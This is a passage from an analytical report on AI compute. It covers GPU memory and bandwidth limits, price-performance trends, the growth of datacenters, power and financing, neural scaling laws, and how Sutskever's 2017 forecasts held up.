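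They also timed three older language models on an Intel processor. GPT-2, which generates one token at a time, took much longer than BERT-Base, which reads a whole passage at once, although the two are almost the same size and do about as much arithmetic. The comparison is clean, but it uses a batch of one, the worst case for memory. The researchers accept in a footnote that the result may not apply to large batches or to reading long documents. Their conclusion that memory has become the main bottleneck is right for serving a few users or long texts, but too strong for a busy service handling short texts.

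### A limit on very large training runs

Data movement eventually limits training too. To finish a larger run in the same time, a developer adds GPUs, so each GPU gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication and does less arithmetic per byte moved.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs to find where this starts to matter. They counted a run as efficient if its utilisation stayed above 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. With H100s in servers of eight, the largest efficient run is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the size that Brockman's forecast implied for mid-2023. The limit is slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100's arithmetic speed increased more than its bandwidth did.

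A harder limit comes from latency. Assume that a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, a standard rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. With b tokens per batch, that takes 20N / b steps. Each step has to pass through every layer forwards and backwards, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way, and each multiplication involves some minimum delay. The steps fit into the available time only if

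N ≤ (training time × b) / (80 × layers × delay)

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* assumes a three-month training run, 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds. Under those assumptions, the largest model that can be trained has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Buying more GPUs doesn't raise this limit.

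Both limits depend heavily on batch size. In a simplified version of the model, doubling the batch quadruples the largest possible run. But beyond some "critical" size, a larger batch barely improves each update, as Facebook found with ResNet-50. There is little published research on how that critical size grows as AI models get larger. In Epoch AI's main scenario, batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, and efficient training ends at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With a faster growth rate from another 2024 study, it ends at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and with a rate that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported, it ends at 3 × 10³³.

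Better hardware helps less, unless several things improve together:

| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run, FLOP |
|---|---|
| H100s with ordinary networks | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |

The threshold is a weak forecast because it changes by a factor of 100,000 with one poorly known input, but it is still relevant to plans for this decade. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the datacenter campuses under discussion for 2030 would have enough power for training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and most of that range is above the H100 threshold. In 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs to reach the threshold in about three years. By its own figures, it would take about four, since the largest known run was then 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training compute was growing four- to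 fivefold a year.

### What engineers did about it

The main response was HBM, which gave Nvidia's GPUs most of their extra bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks and denser chips are harder to make. Ordinary memory got cheaper over roughly the same period.

Lower precision reduces the number of bytes per weight. At 4 bits, the example model shrinks to 35 GB, and the limit for one user rises from 137 to about 550 tokens per second. Gholami and colleagues found that finished models usually lose little accuracy at 4 bits, but that training much below 16 bits was still difficult. On Rubin, 4-bit precision also makes the arithmetic units harder to keep busy. Arithmetic is nearly nine times as fast as at 16 bits, but the weights are still a quarter of the size, so it takes 456 simultaneous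 users to reach peak speed instead of 208.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. This cuts the arithmetic per token and, for a single user, the number of bytes read. But memory has to hold every expert, and the tokens in a batch go to different experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts. If each token uses eight, each expert processes on average one token in 32, and it would take about 6,700 users to keep a Rubin GPU busy at 16 bits.

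Models too large for one GPU need fast links between GPUs. NVLink bandwidth rose from 160 GB per second in 2016 to 3,000 in 2026, doubling every 2.4 years, much faster than the general interconnect trend that Gholami and colleagues measured. According to figures from Hardwareluxx, most of the increase came from adding links, from 4 per GPU to 36, while each link became only about twice as fast.

Nvidia also connected more GPUs this way. An H100 server joined eight, and a Rubin rack joins 72, with 20,700 GB of memory in total. This gives part of the benefit of the "NVLink speed between all GPUs" case above, but only inside the rack. Text generation gains less from the extra bandwidth because its messages are small and frequent. Ma and Patterson argue that designers should now prioritize low latency over high bandwidth, for instance by arranging networks so that messages make fewer hops.

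Another approach is to keep the weights on the processor, in a fast kind of memory called SRAM. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU has about 500 MB of SRAM and moves roughly 80,000 GB per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). It can read its entire memory in about 6 microseconds, while a Rubin GPU takes 15 milliseconds to read its own. But even a rack of 256 LPUs holds only 128 GB, which is less than half as much as one Rubin and too little for the example model at 16 bits.

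Ma and Patterson note that Groq and Cerebras both began with SRAM-only chips but later had to add external memory because language models outgrew the SRAM. Nvidia, which bought Groq's business for $20 billion, uses its Rubin GPUs for prefill and Groq's LPUs for decode. Nvidia claims that this combination produces 35 times as much output per megawatt as GPUs alone for trillion-parameter models, the case that suits the design best.

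Engineers are turning to flash, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, for more capacity. Nvidia already sells a flash storage rack that holds key-value caches. A proposed type, high-bandwidth flash, would stack flash chips as HBM stacks DRAM chips. Ma and Patterson expect a stack to hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as HBM4, and to read at the same speed. But reading all 512 GB would take 0.3 seconds, so a model that filled the stack and used every weight for every token would produce about three tokens per second. The design better suits mixture-of-experts models, which read only some of their weights for each token.

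Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so Ma and Patterson would use it for weights and keep the constantly changing cache in ordinary memory. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, studied systems that store both in flash. They found that flash allows larger batches and needs fewer GPUs, but only if it reads about as fast as HBM and becomes much more durable.

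### How far FLOP/s alone misleads

Someone in 2016 who had correctly predicted a 190-fold rise in 16-bit speed by 2026 would have been wrong about much of what a GPU does:

| Task | Main limit | Rise from the P100 to Rubin | Overestimate from FLOP/s alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with large matrices | Arithmetic | Up to 190-fold | Small |
| Generating text for one user | Memory bandwidth | 26-fold | 7-fold |
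| Exchanging data between GPUs | NVLink | 19-fold | 10-fold |
| Holding long texts in memory | Memory capacity | 18-fold | 11-fold |

Counting each chip at its lowest precision makes the error larger. Peak speed then rises about 1,700-fold while the limit for one user rises 105-fold, so peak speed overstates the gain by a factor of 16. The error also depends on the starting year. From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed overstates the gain for one user by only 50%, and from the H100 to Rubin it understates the gain by about 30%.

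Peak speed is most misleading when used to predict how fast a single copy of a model will run. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Rubin's arithmetic speed would allow 28,600 tokens per second for one user, but its memory bandwidth limits it to 137. Comparisons between a GPU's FLOP/s and a brain's have the same weakness. They can be fair for hundreds of copies running together, but for one copy at 16 bits they can overestimate the GPU by a factor of about 200, as much as Nvidia's top GPUs gained in ten years.

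## Prices, spending and the size of clusters from 2019 to 2026

Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, reaching $60 billion, according to sales estimates from Epoch AI. Computing power per dollar rose only 2.5-fold. Chip makers therefore sold about 40 times as much computing power per quarter, mostly because customers spent more. Moravec and Kurzweil had extrapolated how much computing power a fixed $1,000 would buy, so their curves left out the growth in spending, which was the larger factor.

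### Estimates of computation per dollar

Published doubling times for GPU price-performance range from 1.5 to 4.4 years. The Median Group, a small research organisation, found 1.5 years in 2018, and Bergal found 4.4 years for AI Impacts in 2019. Epoch AI compared both figures with a larger dataset in 2022. Later studies added data on datacenter GPUs and actual sales.

| Estimate | What it covers | Doubling time, years | Rise if extended for ten years |
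|---|---|---|---|
| Median Group, 2018 | Nvidia and AMD GPUs, 32-bit | 1.5 | 100-fold |
| Bergal, 2019 | GPUs, 32-bit | 4.4 | 5-fold |
| Bergal, 2019 | GPUs, 16-bit | 3.0 | 10-fold |
| Bergal, 2019 | GPUs, 16-bit fused multiply-add | 1.8 | 47-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs from 2006–2021, 32-bit | 2.46 | 17-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 of those GPUs, used in machine learning | 2.07 | 28-fold |
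| Epoch AI, 2022 | The best value in each month | 2.95 | 10-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia datacenter GPUs from 2007–2025, 16-bit | 2.0 | 31-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips sold in 2023–2025, weighted by spending | 1.7 | 54-fold |

Bergal's three figures depend heavily on the type of arithmetic. Her 1.8-year figure is for the operation that tensor cores do, so it includes the one-time jump they brought. Epoch AI also suspects that her method left only nine data points, too few for a reliable slope.

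The Median Group's 1.5 years and Bergal's 4.4 are both for 32-bit numbers, so the type of arithmetic can't explain the gap. Epoch AI combined the Median Group's data with a second set and dropped every GPU from before 2006 because it could not check their speeds against data sheets. It also found errors in the Median Group's estimates, which the group later corrected. The larger dataset gave 2.46 years, with a confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72, so the 1.5-year figure is probably the least reliable in the table.

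GPUs used in machine learning seem to improve faster, with a doubling time of 2.07 years, but the interval around that estimate is much wider (1.54 to 3.13). Epoch AI thinks laboratories may have started buying better GPUs, which would steepen the curve even if the technology improved no faster than before.

The 2026 estimate instead measures how much computing power customers got for the money they actually spent. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits per number, so doubling the speed by halving the precision doesn't change the result. This avoids the main problem with Huang's law. Price-performance grew 49% a year by this measure, with a confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

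Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300. The estimated overall rate depends on the method, because the data cover only 12 quarters and one change of chip generation. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives 40% a year, a doubling time of about two years.

A comparison over a longer period supports the faster figure. The GB300, which pairs Nvidia's B300 GPU with an Nvidia CPU, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation. It has about 200 times the performance, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over those nine years, performance per dollar also doubled every 1.7 years.

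Profit margins affect these numbers too. Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. But Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made, while Nvidia's prices include its profit. If competition forced Nvidia to charge less, there would be a one-time jump in price-performance.

### Memory per dollar

According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the launch price of Nvidia's fastest GPU rose 22.7% a year between 2007 and 2025, which offset most of the improvement in memory. Capacity grew 29.8% a year, but capacity per dollar grew only about 5.8% (1.298 / 1.227 ≈ 1.058). Bandwidth per dollar grew 5.6% a year. At these rates, both measures take more than 12 years to double.

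| Top Nvidia GPUs | Growth per dollar per year | Rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | About 37% | 24-fold |
| Memory capacity | 5.8% | 1.8-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.6% | 1.7-fold |

The memory figures are slightly better across all Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, at 9.0% for capacity and 7.8% for bandwidth. These prices are not adjusted for inflation, so the real gains are a little larger.

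The 1,250 H100s needed to store Cannell's 100 trillion synapses cost $37.5 million at $30,000 each. At an improvement of 5.8% a year, that cost takes 12 years to halve. Generating text for a single user depends on bandwidth, so a forecaster who used arithmetic per dollar would greatly overestimate how quickly its cost falls.

### The claim of faster-than-exponential growth

A 2023 blog post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, argues that all these doubling times are too long. It extends Kurzweil's chart of computing since 1900 and finds that the doubling time keeps shrinking, reaching 0.93 years by 2023. If that trend continued, computation would be about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about ten times cheaper under ordinary exponential growth.

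The argument is that every technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a study of GPUs alone would show one technology flattening out but not whatever replaces it. This is a reasonable worry about short datasets, and transistors did replace vacuum tubes in a similar way. But the author fitted the curve by eye and did not identify a successor to the GPU.

A former chip designer listed in the comments the cheapest computation available at different dates. A 100-fold improvement took six years starting in 1997, nine years starting in 2003 and eleven years starting in 2012. The doubling time therefore lengthened from 0.9 to 1.7 years, the opposite of the post's prediction.

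Sales since then are also evidence against a doubling time of 0.93 years. At that rate, price-performance would have risen almost eightfold between early 2023 and late 2025, but it rose 2.5-fold. The tenfold gain over seven years that the post described as too pessimistic equals 39% a year, close to the measured rate.

### How fast clusters grew

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 AI clusters that opened between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

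| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Total 16-bit speed | 2.5-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold |
| Speed per chip | 1.6-fold |
| Power | 2.0-fold |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9-fold |

Clusters became about 2.5 times as fast each year, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold. Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in cost gives a 1.3-fold annual increase in speed per dollar, or a doubling every 2.5 years. This rate, although calculated from whole clusters, nearly matches Epoch AI's 2022 estimate.

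The fastest single cluster grew more slowly than this trend. In January 2019 it was Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 V100s and a peak of about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips and 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Peak performance rose 57-fold in a little over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that several clusters from 2017 and 2018, which mainly served scientific research, lie well above their trend line.

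Growth in the size of the largest clusters has since sped up. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed.

| Date | Largest site | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
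| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, used by Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| July 2026, as projected in June | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |

Cannell doubted in 2015 that 100,000 GPUs could work together, and nine years later a site had that many.

As of November 2026, which site was largest depended on the measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. But these estimates are often off by tens of per cent, so the order of the top two is uncertain. An entry in Epoch AI's database puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which would rank it first.

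Colossus 2 also seems to lead in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that the site has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Colossus 2 would therefore have roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents.

A large site isn't necessarily one large cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one site, whether or not a network joins them, and the owner may divide the chips among many jobs. If all 1.2 million H100 equivalents trained one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

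### OpenAI's computing bill

Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, up from about $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). That is an increase of almost 1,700-fold in nine years, or 2.3-fold a year. If each dollar also bought 37 times as much computing power, as the comparison between the P100 and the GB300 suggests, OpenAI's computing power grew about 60,000-fold, with higher spending contributing far more than better chips.

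In 2017, Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion in total. Brockman recalled the same figure in an interview with Goldman (2025), *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, and said the founders realised then that they would need datacenters. OpenAI now expects to spend five times as much in a single year, but much of that pays for running ChatGPT and other products, so it can't be compared directly with the cost of a research cluster.

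### The 3.4-month doubling after AlphaGo Zero

Training compute grew much more slowly than OpenAI's 2018 curve implied. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 came out 65 months later, in March 2023. At one doubling every 3.4 months, that is 19.1 doublings:

1.5 × 10²³ × 2^19.1 = about 8.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The extrapolation from the 2018 trend is more than 4,000 times that estimate. On that trend, a model would have used as much computation as GPT-4 by October 2019.

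Training compute grew only about 2.5-fold a year from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4. This exaggerates the slowdown, because AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than most systems of its time. Pilz and colleagues give 4.1-fold a year for notable models since 2010, and Epoch AI found about fivefold a year for the largest language models since 2020. At fivefold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months and grows about 3,000-fold in five years, compared with about 200,000-fold at the 2018 rate.

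Even fivefold growth is faster than the 2.5-fold growth in cluster speed. The rest must come from longer runs, better utilisation, lower precision, or using more of the largest clusters for training. Using more of these clusters helped because the fastest machines of 2019 mostly did scientific work. Companies' share of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. But a laboratory can gain little more this way once its biggest run occupies its biggest cluster for months.

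### Brockman's and Carey's predictions

Brockman told Congress in June 2018 that the trend would continue for five years, although his written statement was more cautious and was correct. Five more years of the trend implied a training run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2023. Training GPT-4 took about a thousandth of that. A 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP run would take about 16 months even on all of Colossus 2, at 40% utilisation.

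He was also wrong that existing kinds of hardware would be enough. Performing 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days at the same utilisation would have taken about 6.5 million H100s, roughly seven times as many as Nvidia sold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's sales estimates. At $30,000 each, they would have cost $195 billion, just under the $200 billion that Carey set as a ceiling for the US government.

Carey's prediction was more accurate. He expected companies to fall behind the trend by the end of 2022 unless chips became much cheaper, and they did fall behind. But they never came close to his $20 billion limit for a single experiment. Training GPT-4 in 90 days would take about 21,000 A100s at 40% utilisation. At roughly $12,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures, those chips would cost about $250 million, just over 1% of the limit. This doesn't contradict Carey, who had called his dates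 upper bounds, but reaching his limit can't be why growth slowed when it did.

Total spending later far exceeded both ceilings. The four largest cloud companies spent $224 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026), and in May 2026 analysts expected $600–700 billion for the year. Companies can now justify spending far more than the annual research budgets that Carey had in mind, because they also earn money by using the same chips to run models for customers.

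A single training run can still fall within his limit. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle cost about $39 billion. If the site lasts four years, using all of it for three months costs about $2.5 billion, not counting electricity and staff.

### Electricity and construction time

Pilz and colleagues calculate that if growth continues at the 2019–2025 rates, the leading cluster of June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9,000 MW of power. They think companies can probably get the chips and the money. Electricity is harder to get, because 9,000 MW is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no existing industrial site uses that much.

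So far, power has kept up. Colossus needed about 300 MW in March 2025, and the largest sites had more than three times that by November 2026. Epoch AI expects the largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, close to the 2,400 MW that doubling every 13 months would give. The leading site would then have to grow fourfold in two years to reach 9,000 MW by mid-2030.

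Better chips get more computation from the same electricity. The Abilene site, which uses many of Nvidia's B300s, has about 1.02 million H100 equivalents on 824 MW, while New Carlisle has 818,000 on 1,037 MW. Abilene therefore has 57% more computing power per watt. Companies could also spread one training run over several sites, as Pilz and colleagues expect, but the chips would then have to exchange data over much longer distances.

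Building a site takes time even when the power is available. Epoch AI found that the projects it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1,000 MW, including cooling and other equipment.

Recent projects have run a few months late. Epoch AI forecast that Abilene would pass 1,000 MW in July 2026. The site had 421 MW of computing equipment until late October and reached 824 MW on 1 November, or about 1,070 MW in total if cooling and other equipment add the usual 30%. Epoch AI also projected that New Carlisle would expand to about 820,000 H100 equivalents in June, but dates the expansion to 19 October in its change log.

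Projections for unfinished sites can also change sharply. On 30 October 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100 equivalents to 2.3 million. It had expected the site to have 325,000 Rubin GPUs, and now expects 197,000, plus 202,000 older B300s. The cut may reflect better information about the site rather than a delay, but it shows how uncertain plans for 2027 and 2028 are.

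### Memory supply

The 197,000 Rubin GPUs planned for Cedar Rapids alone need about 1.6 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, at eight stacks each. Only a few companies make this memory.

The evidence of a shortage is mostly indirect. It consists of the price rise that Ma and Patterson reported, the cut to Rubin's bandwidth and the reported tests of Rubin Ultra with less memory. The last two suggest that a shortage may lead to worse GPUs as well as fewer of them. If Nvidia fits slower or smaller memory, a cluster's peak FLOP/s and its count of H100 equivalents stay the same, but the cluster generates text more slowly or holds fewer users' conversations. The usual measures of cluster growth would therefore miss much of the problem.

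### Money

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. It therefore depends on investors and lenders to keep expanding.

In February 2026, OpenAI was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030, according to a Reuters source quoted in CNA's *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*. By July, the total had risen to $856 billion in a presentation to investors, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in over the period, less than it had forecast earlier. The new forecast relies on revenue growing about tenfold, according to Shilov (2026), in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash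 burn through 2030*.

Some of the financing ties chip makers to their customers. Goldman reported in November 2025 that Nvidia had discussed guaranteeing loans for OpenAI's datacenters while taking a stake in the company, and OpenAI would use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI couldn't repay, Nvidia could both lose a customer and owe OpenAI's lenders billions. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, warned that such deals can inflate the companies' valuations.

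Even the larger plan implies slower growth in spending. If the $856 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and spending starts at $50 billion in 2026, it has to rise about 65% a year, compared with 130% a year since 2017. With price-performance improving 49% a year, the amount of computing power OpenAI adds would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute could then keep growing fivefold only if OpenAI devoted more of its chips to training or made its largest runs longer.

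## Whether capability followed compute

Between 2015 and 2017, nobody had measured how much a neural network improves with more computation. Cannell and Dettmers compared computers with brains, and Sutskever argued from a handful of successes. OpenAI's 2018 curve tracked the computation that went into AI systems but not what the systems could do. Over the next few years, researchers at Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind measured part of the relationship between computation and capability.

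### Three scaling laws

Five months after Sutskever's July memo, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, reported experiments that had taken about 50 years of GPU time. The team, at the Chinese internet company Baidu, trained networks on larger and larger portions of a dataset and looked for the best model size at each step. The error followed a power law:

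error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant and β is a negative exponent that sets how quickly the error falls.

| Task | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −0.309 | 9-fold |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10-fold |
| Translation | −0.128 | 225-fold |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 39,000-fold |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would mean that four times or twice as much data, respectively, halves the error. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. The last figure in the table is a long extrapolation, since the word-prediction experiments covered only a 400-fold range of data. Hestness and his co-authors expected every curve to level off eventually, because more data can't remove some errors, such as those caused by mislabelled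 examples.

That law relates error to data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, added model size and computation. They measured a language model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of ln 10, or 2.3. The OpenAI-led team found three formulas, each for the case where only one resource is scarce:

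L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in petaflop/s-days. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The third formula held over eight powers of ten.

Kaplan and his co-authors concluded that most extra computation should go into larger models. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Several laboratories did roughly this. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same number.

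Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this was the wrong split. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the computation at nine levels and varied the model's size. At each level, very small models lacked capacity and very large ones were trained on too little text, so the loss was lowest at a size in between. The best model size and the best number of tokens grew at about the same rate, so with ten times the computation, each should be about 3.2 times larger.

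The earlier team went wrong partly because of how it handled the learning rate, which researchers normally lower towards the end of training. It used one schedule for all its models and took losses from partway through long runs to stand for shorter ones. Those losses were higher than they would have been on a schedule planned for a short run, so training on less data seemed less effective than it is.

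DeepMind tested its result by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as Gopher, roughly 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test, so the law held up over a large extrapolation, although the researchers had only these two runs at that scale.

### What ten times the computation buys

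Under Kaplan and his co-authors' third formula, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. At 1 petaflop/s-day the loss is 2.66, and at 10 it is 2.37. A loss of 2.66 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens, and 2.37 corresponds to about 11. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computation.

The formula has no floor, so it can't hold indefinitely. Hoffmann and his co-authors included one:

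L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

Their published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of DeepMind's lead authors later confirmed. The corrected version is

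L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For Chinchilla this gives 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or 1.974. Ten times the computation, split evenly, lowers the loss to 1.921. A forecaster can describe this as a tiny improvement, because the total loss falls by only 2.7%, or as a large one, because the part above the 1.817 floor falls by a third.

### From loss to ability

A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in test results. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00, 1.3% higher than Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%.

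Loss is an average over all tokens, including the many that any decent model can guess, but an ability may depend on a few difficult ones. An ability may also require many correct steps in a row, in which case steady improvement in the steps looks like a sudden jump in the task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 20-step task in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%.

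Researchers have tried to predict test results from loss, with mixed success. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that results closely followed a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Some abilities appear abruptly, and on some tasks larger models do worse. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss and ability correspond well if the training data stay the same, even when the model's size and design change. Developers constantly change their data, so this correspondence is more useful to a laboratory comparing its own models than to someone forecasting the whole field.

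Projected computing power can therefore give a reasonable estimate of future loss, but it is a poor guide to when a particular ability will arrive. None of these laws identifies a loss that corresponds to AGI.

### Sutskever's forecasts of July 2017

Sutskever made his forecasts without any of these laws, and he attached dates to them.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Not close | Wrong |
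| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Plausible claims by 2026 | Probably right, about six years late |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | Top result at a major contest in September 2025 | Right, at least five years late |
| Convincing chatbots, none passing the Turing test | July 2020 | Fluent but unreliable chatbots, no pass | Mostly right |
| A real chance of AGI from an overnight experiment | July 2021 at the earliest | Far less computation than he expected | Wrong |

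The robotics forecast was the clearest miss. In his June update, which OpenAI later published, Sutskever promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of balls. OpenAI's hand solved the cube in October 2019, 22 months late. It succeeded only 20% of the time from the hardest starting positions, and conventional software worked out the moves. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021. Sutskever also wrongly predicted that his colleagues would completely solve adversarial examples by August 2017. A year after that date, outside researchers were still breaking most of the newest defences.

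The theorem forecast was already true in one sense, because in 1996 a conventional theorem-proving program had proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s. Sutskever presumably meant a neural network, and none had done anything similar by 2020. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. They include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem. A computer has checked many of the proofs step by step, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

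In programming contests, DeepMind's AlphaCode reached about the level of the median contestant in 2022. At the 2025 world finals of the main university contest, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. AI systems still didn't beat the best humans consistently, since a human programmer had beaten OpenAI's entry at a contest in Tokyo two months earlier.

Whether the chatbot forecast came true depends on what "convincing" means. GPT-3, which appeared in mid-2020, wrote fluent paragraphs but often contradicted itself. Sutskever was right that no system would pass the Turing test by then. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that judges in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

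His AGI forecast depended on both enough computation and an algorithm that had yet to be found. The memo didn't say how much computation, but it can be estimated from his other numbers. An overnight run of ten hours on the 5,000 GPUs he wanted, at the P100's speed and 40% utilisation, comes to about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. On hardware 10,000 times faster, the same run would have reached 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's entire training. On 5,000 A100s, the best Nvidia GPUs available in 2021, it would have reached nearly 700 times less than that. OpenAI did reach 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with GPT-4, using far more chip time than one night on 5,000 GPUs, and the result was very useful but not AGI by most definitions.

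He expected the algorithm to come from AI agents competing in a simulation. In June he had explained that competitors always give each other a suitable challenge, so researchers get "something out of nothing". The systems that fulfilled his forecasts were instead first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. In 2016 he had told Musk that the field was "doing pretty badly with language", and the July memo barely mentions language. Later training on problems with checkable answers resembles his plan in that the model learns by trial and error, but it doesn't need opponents.

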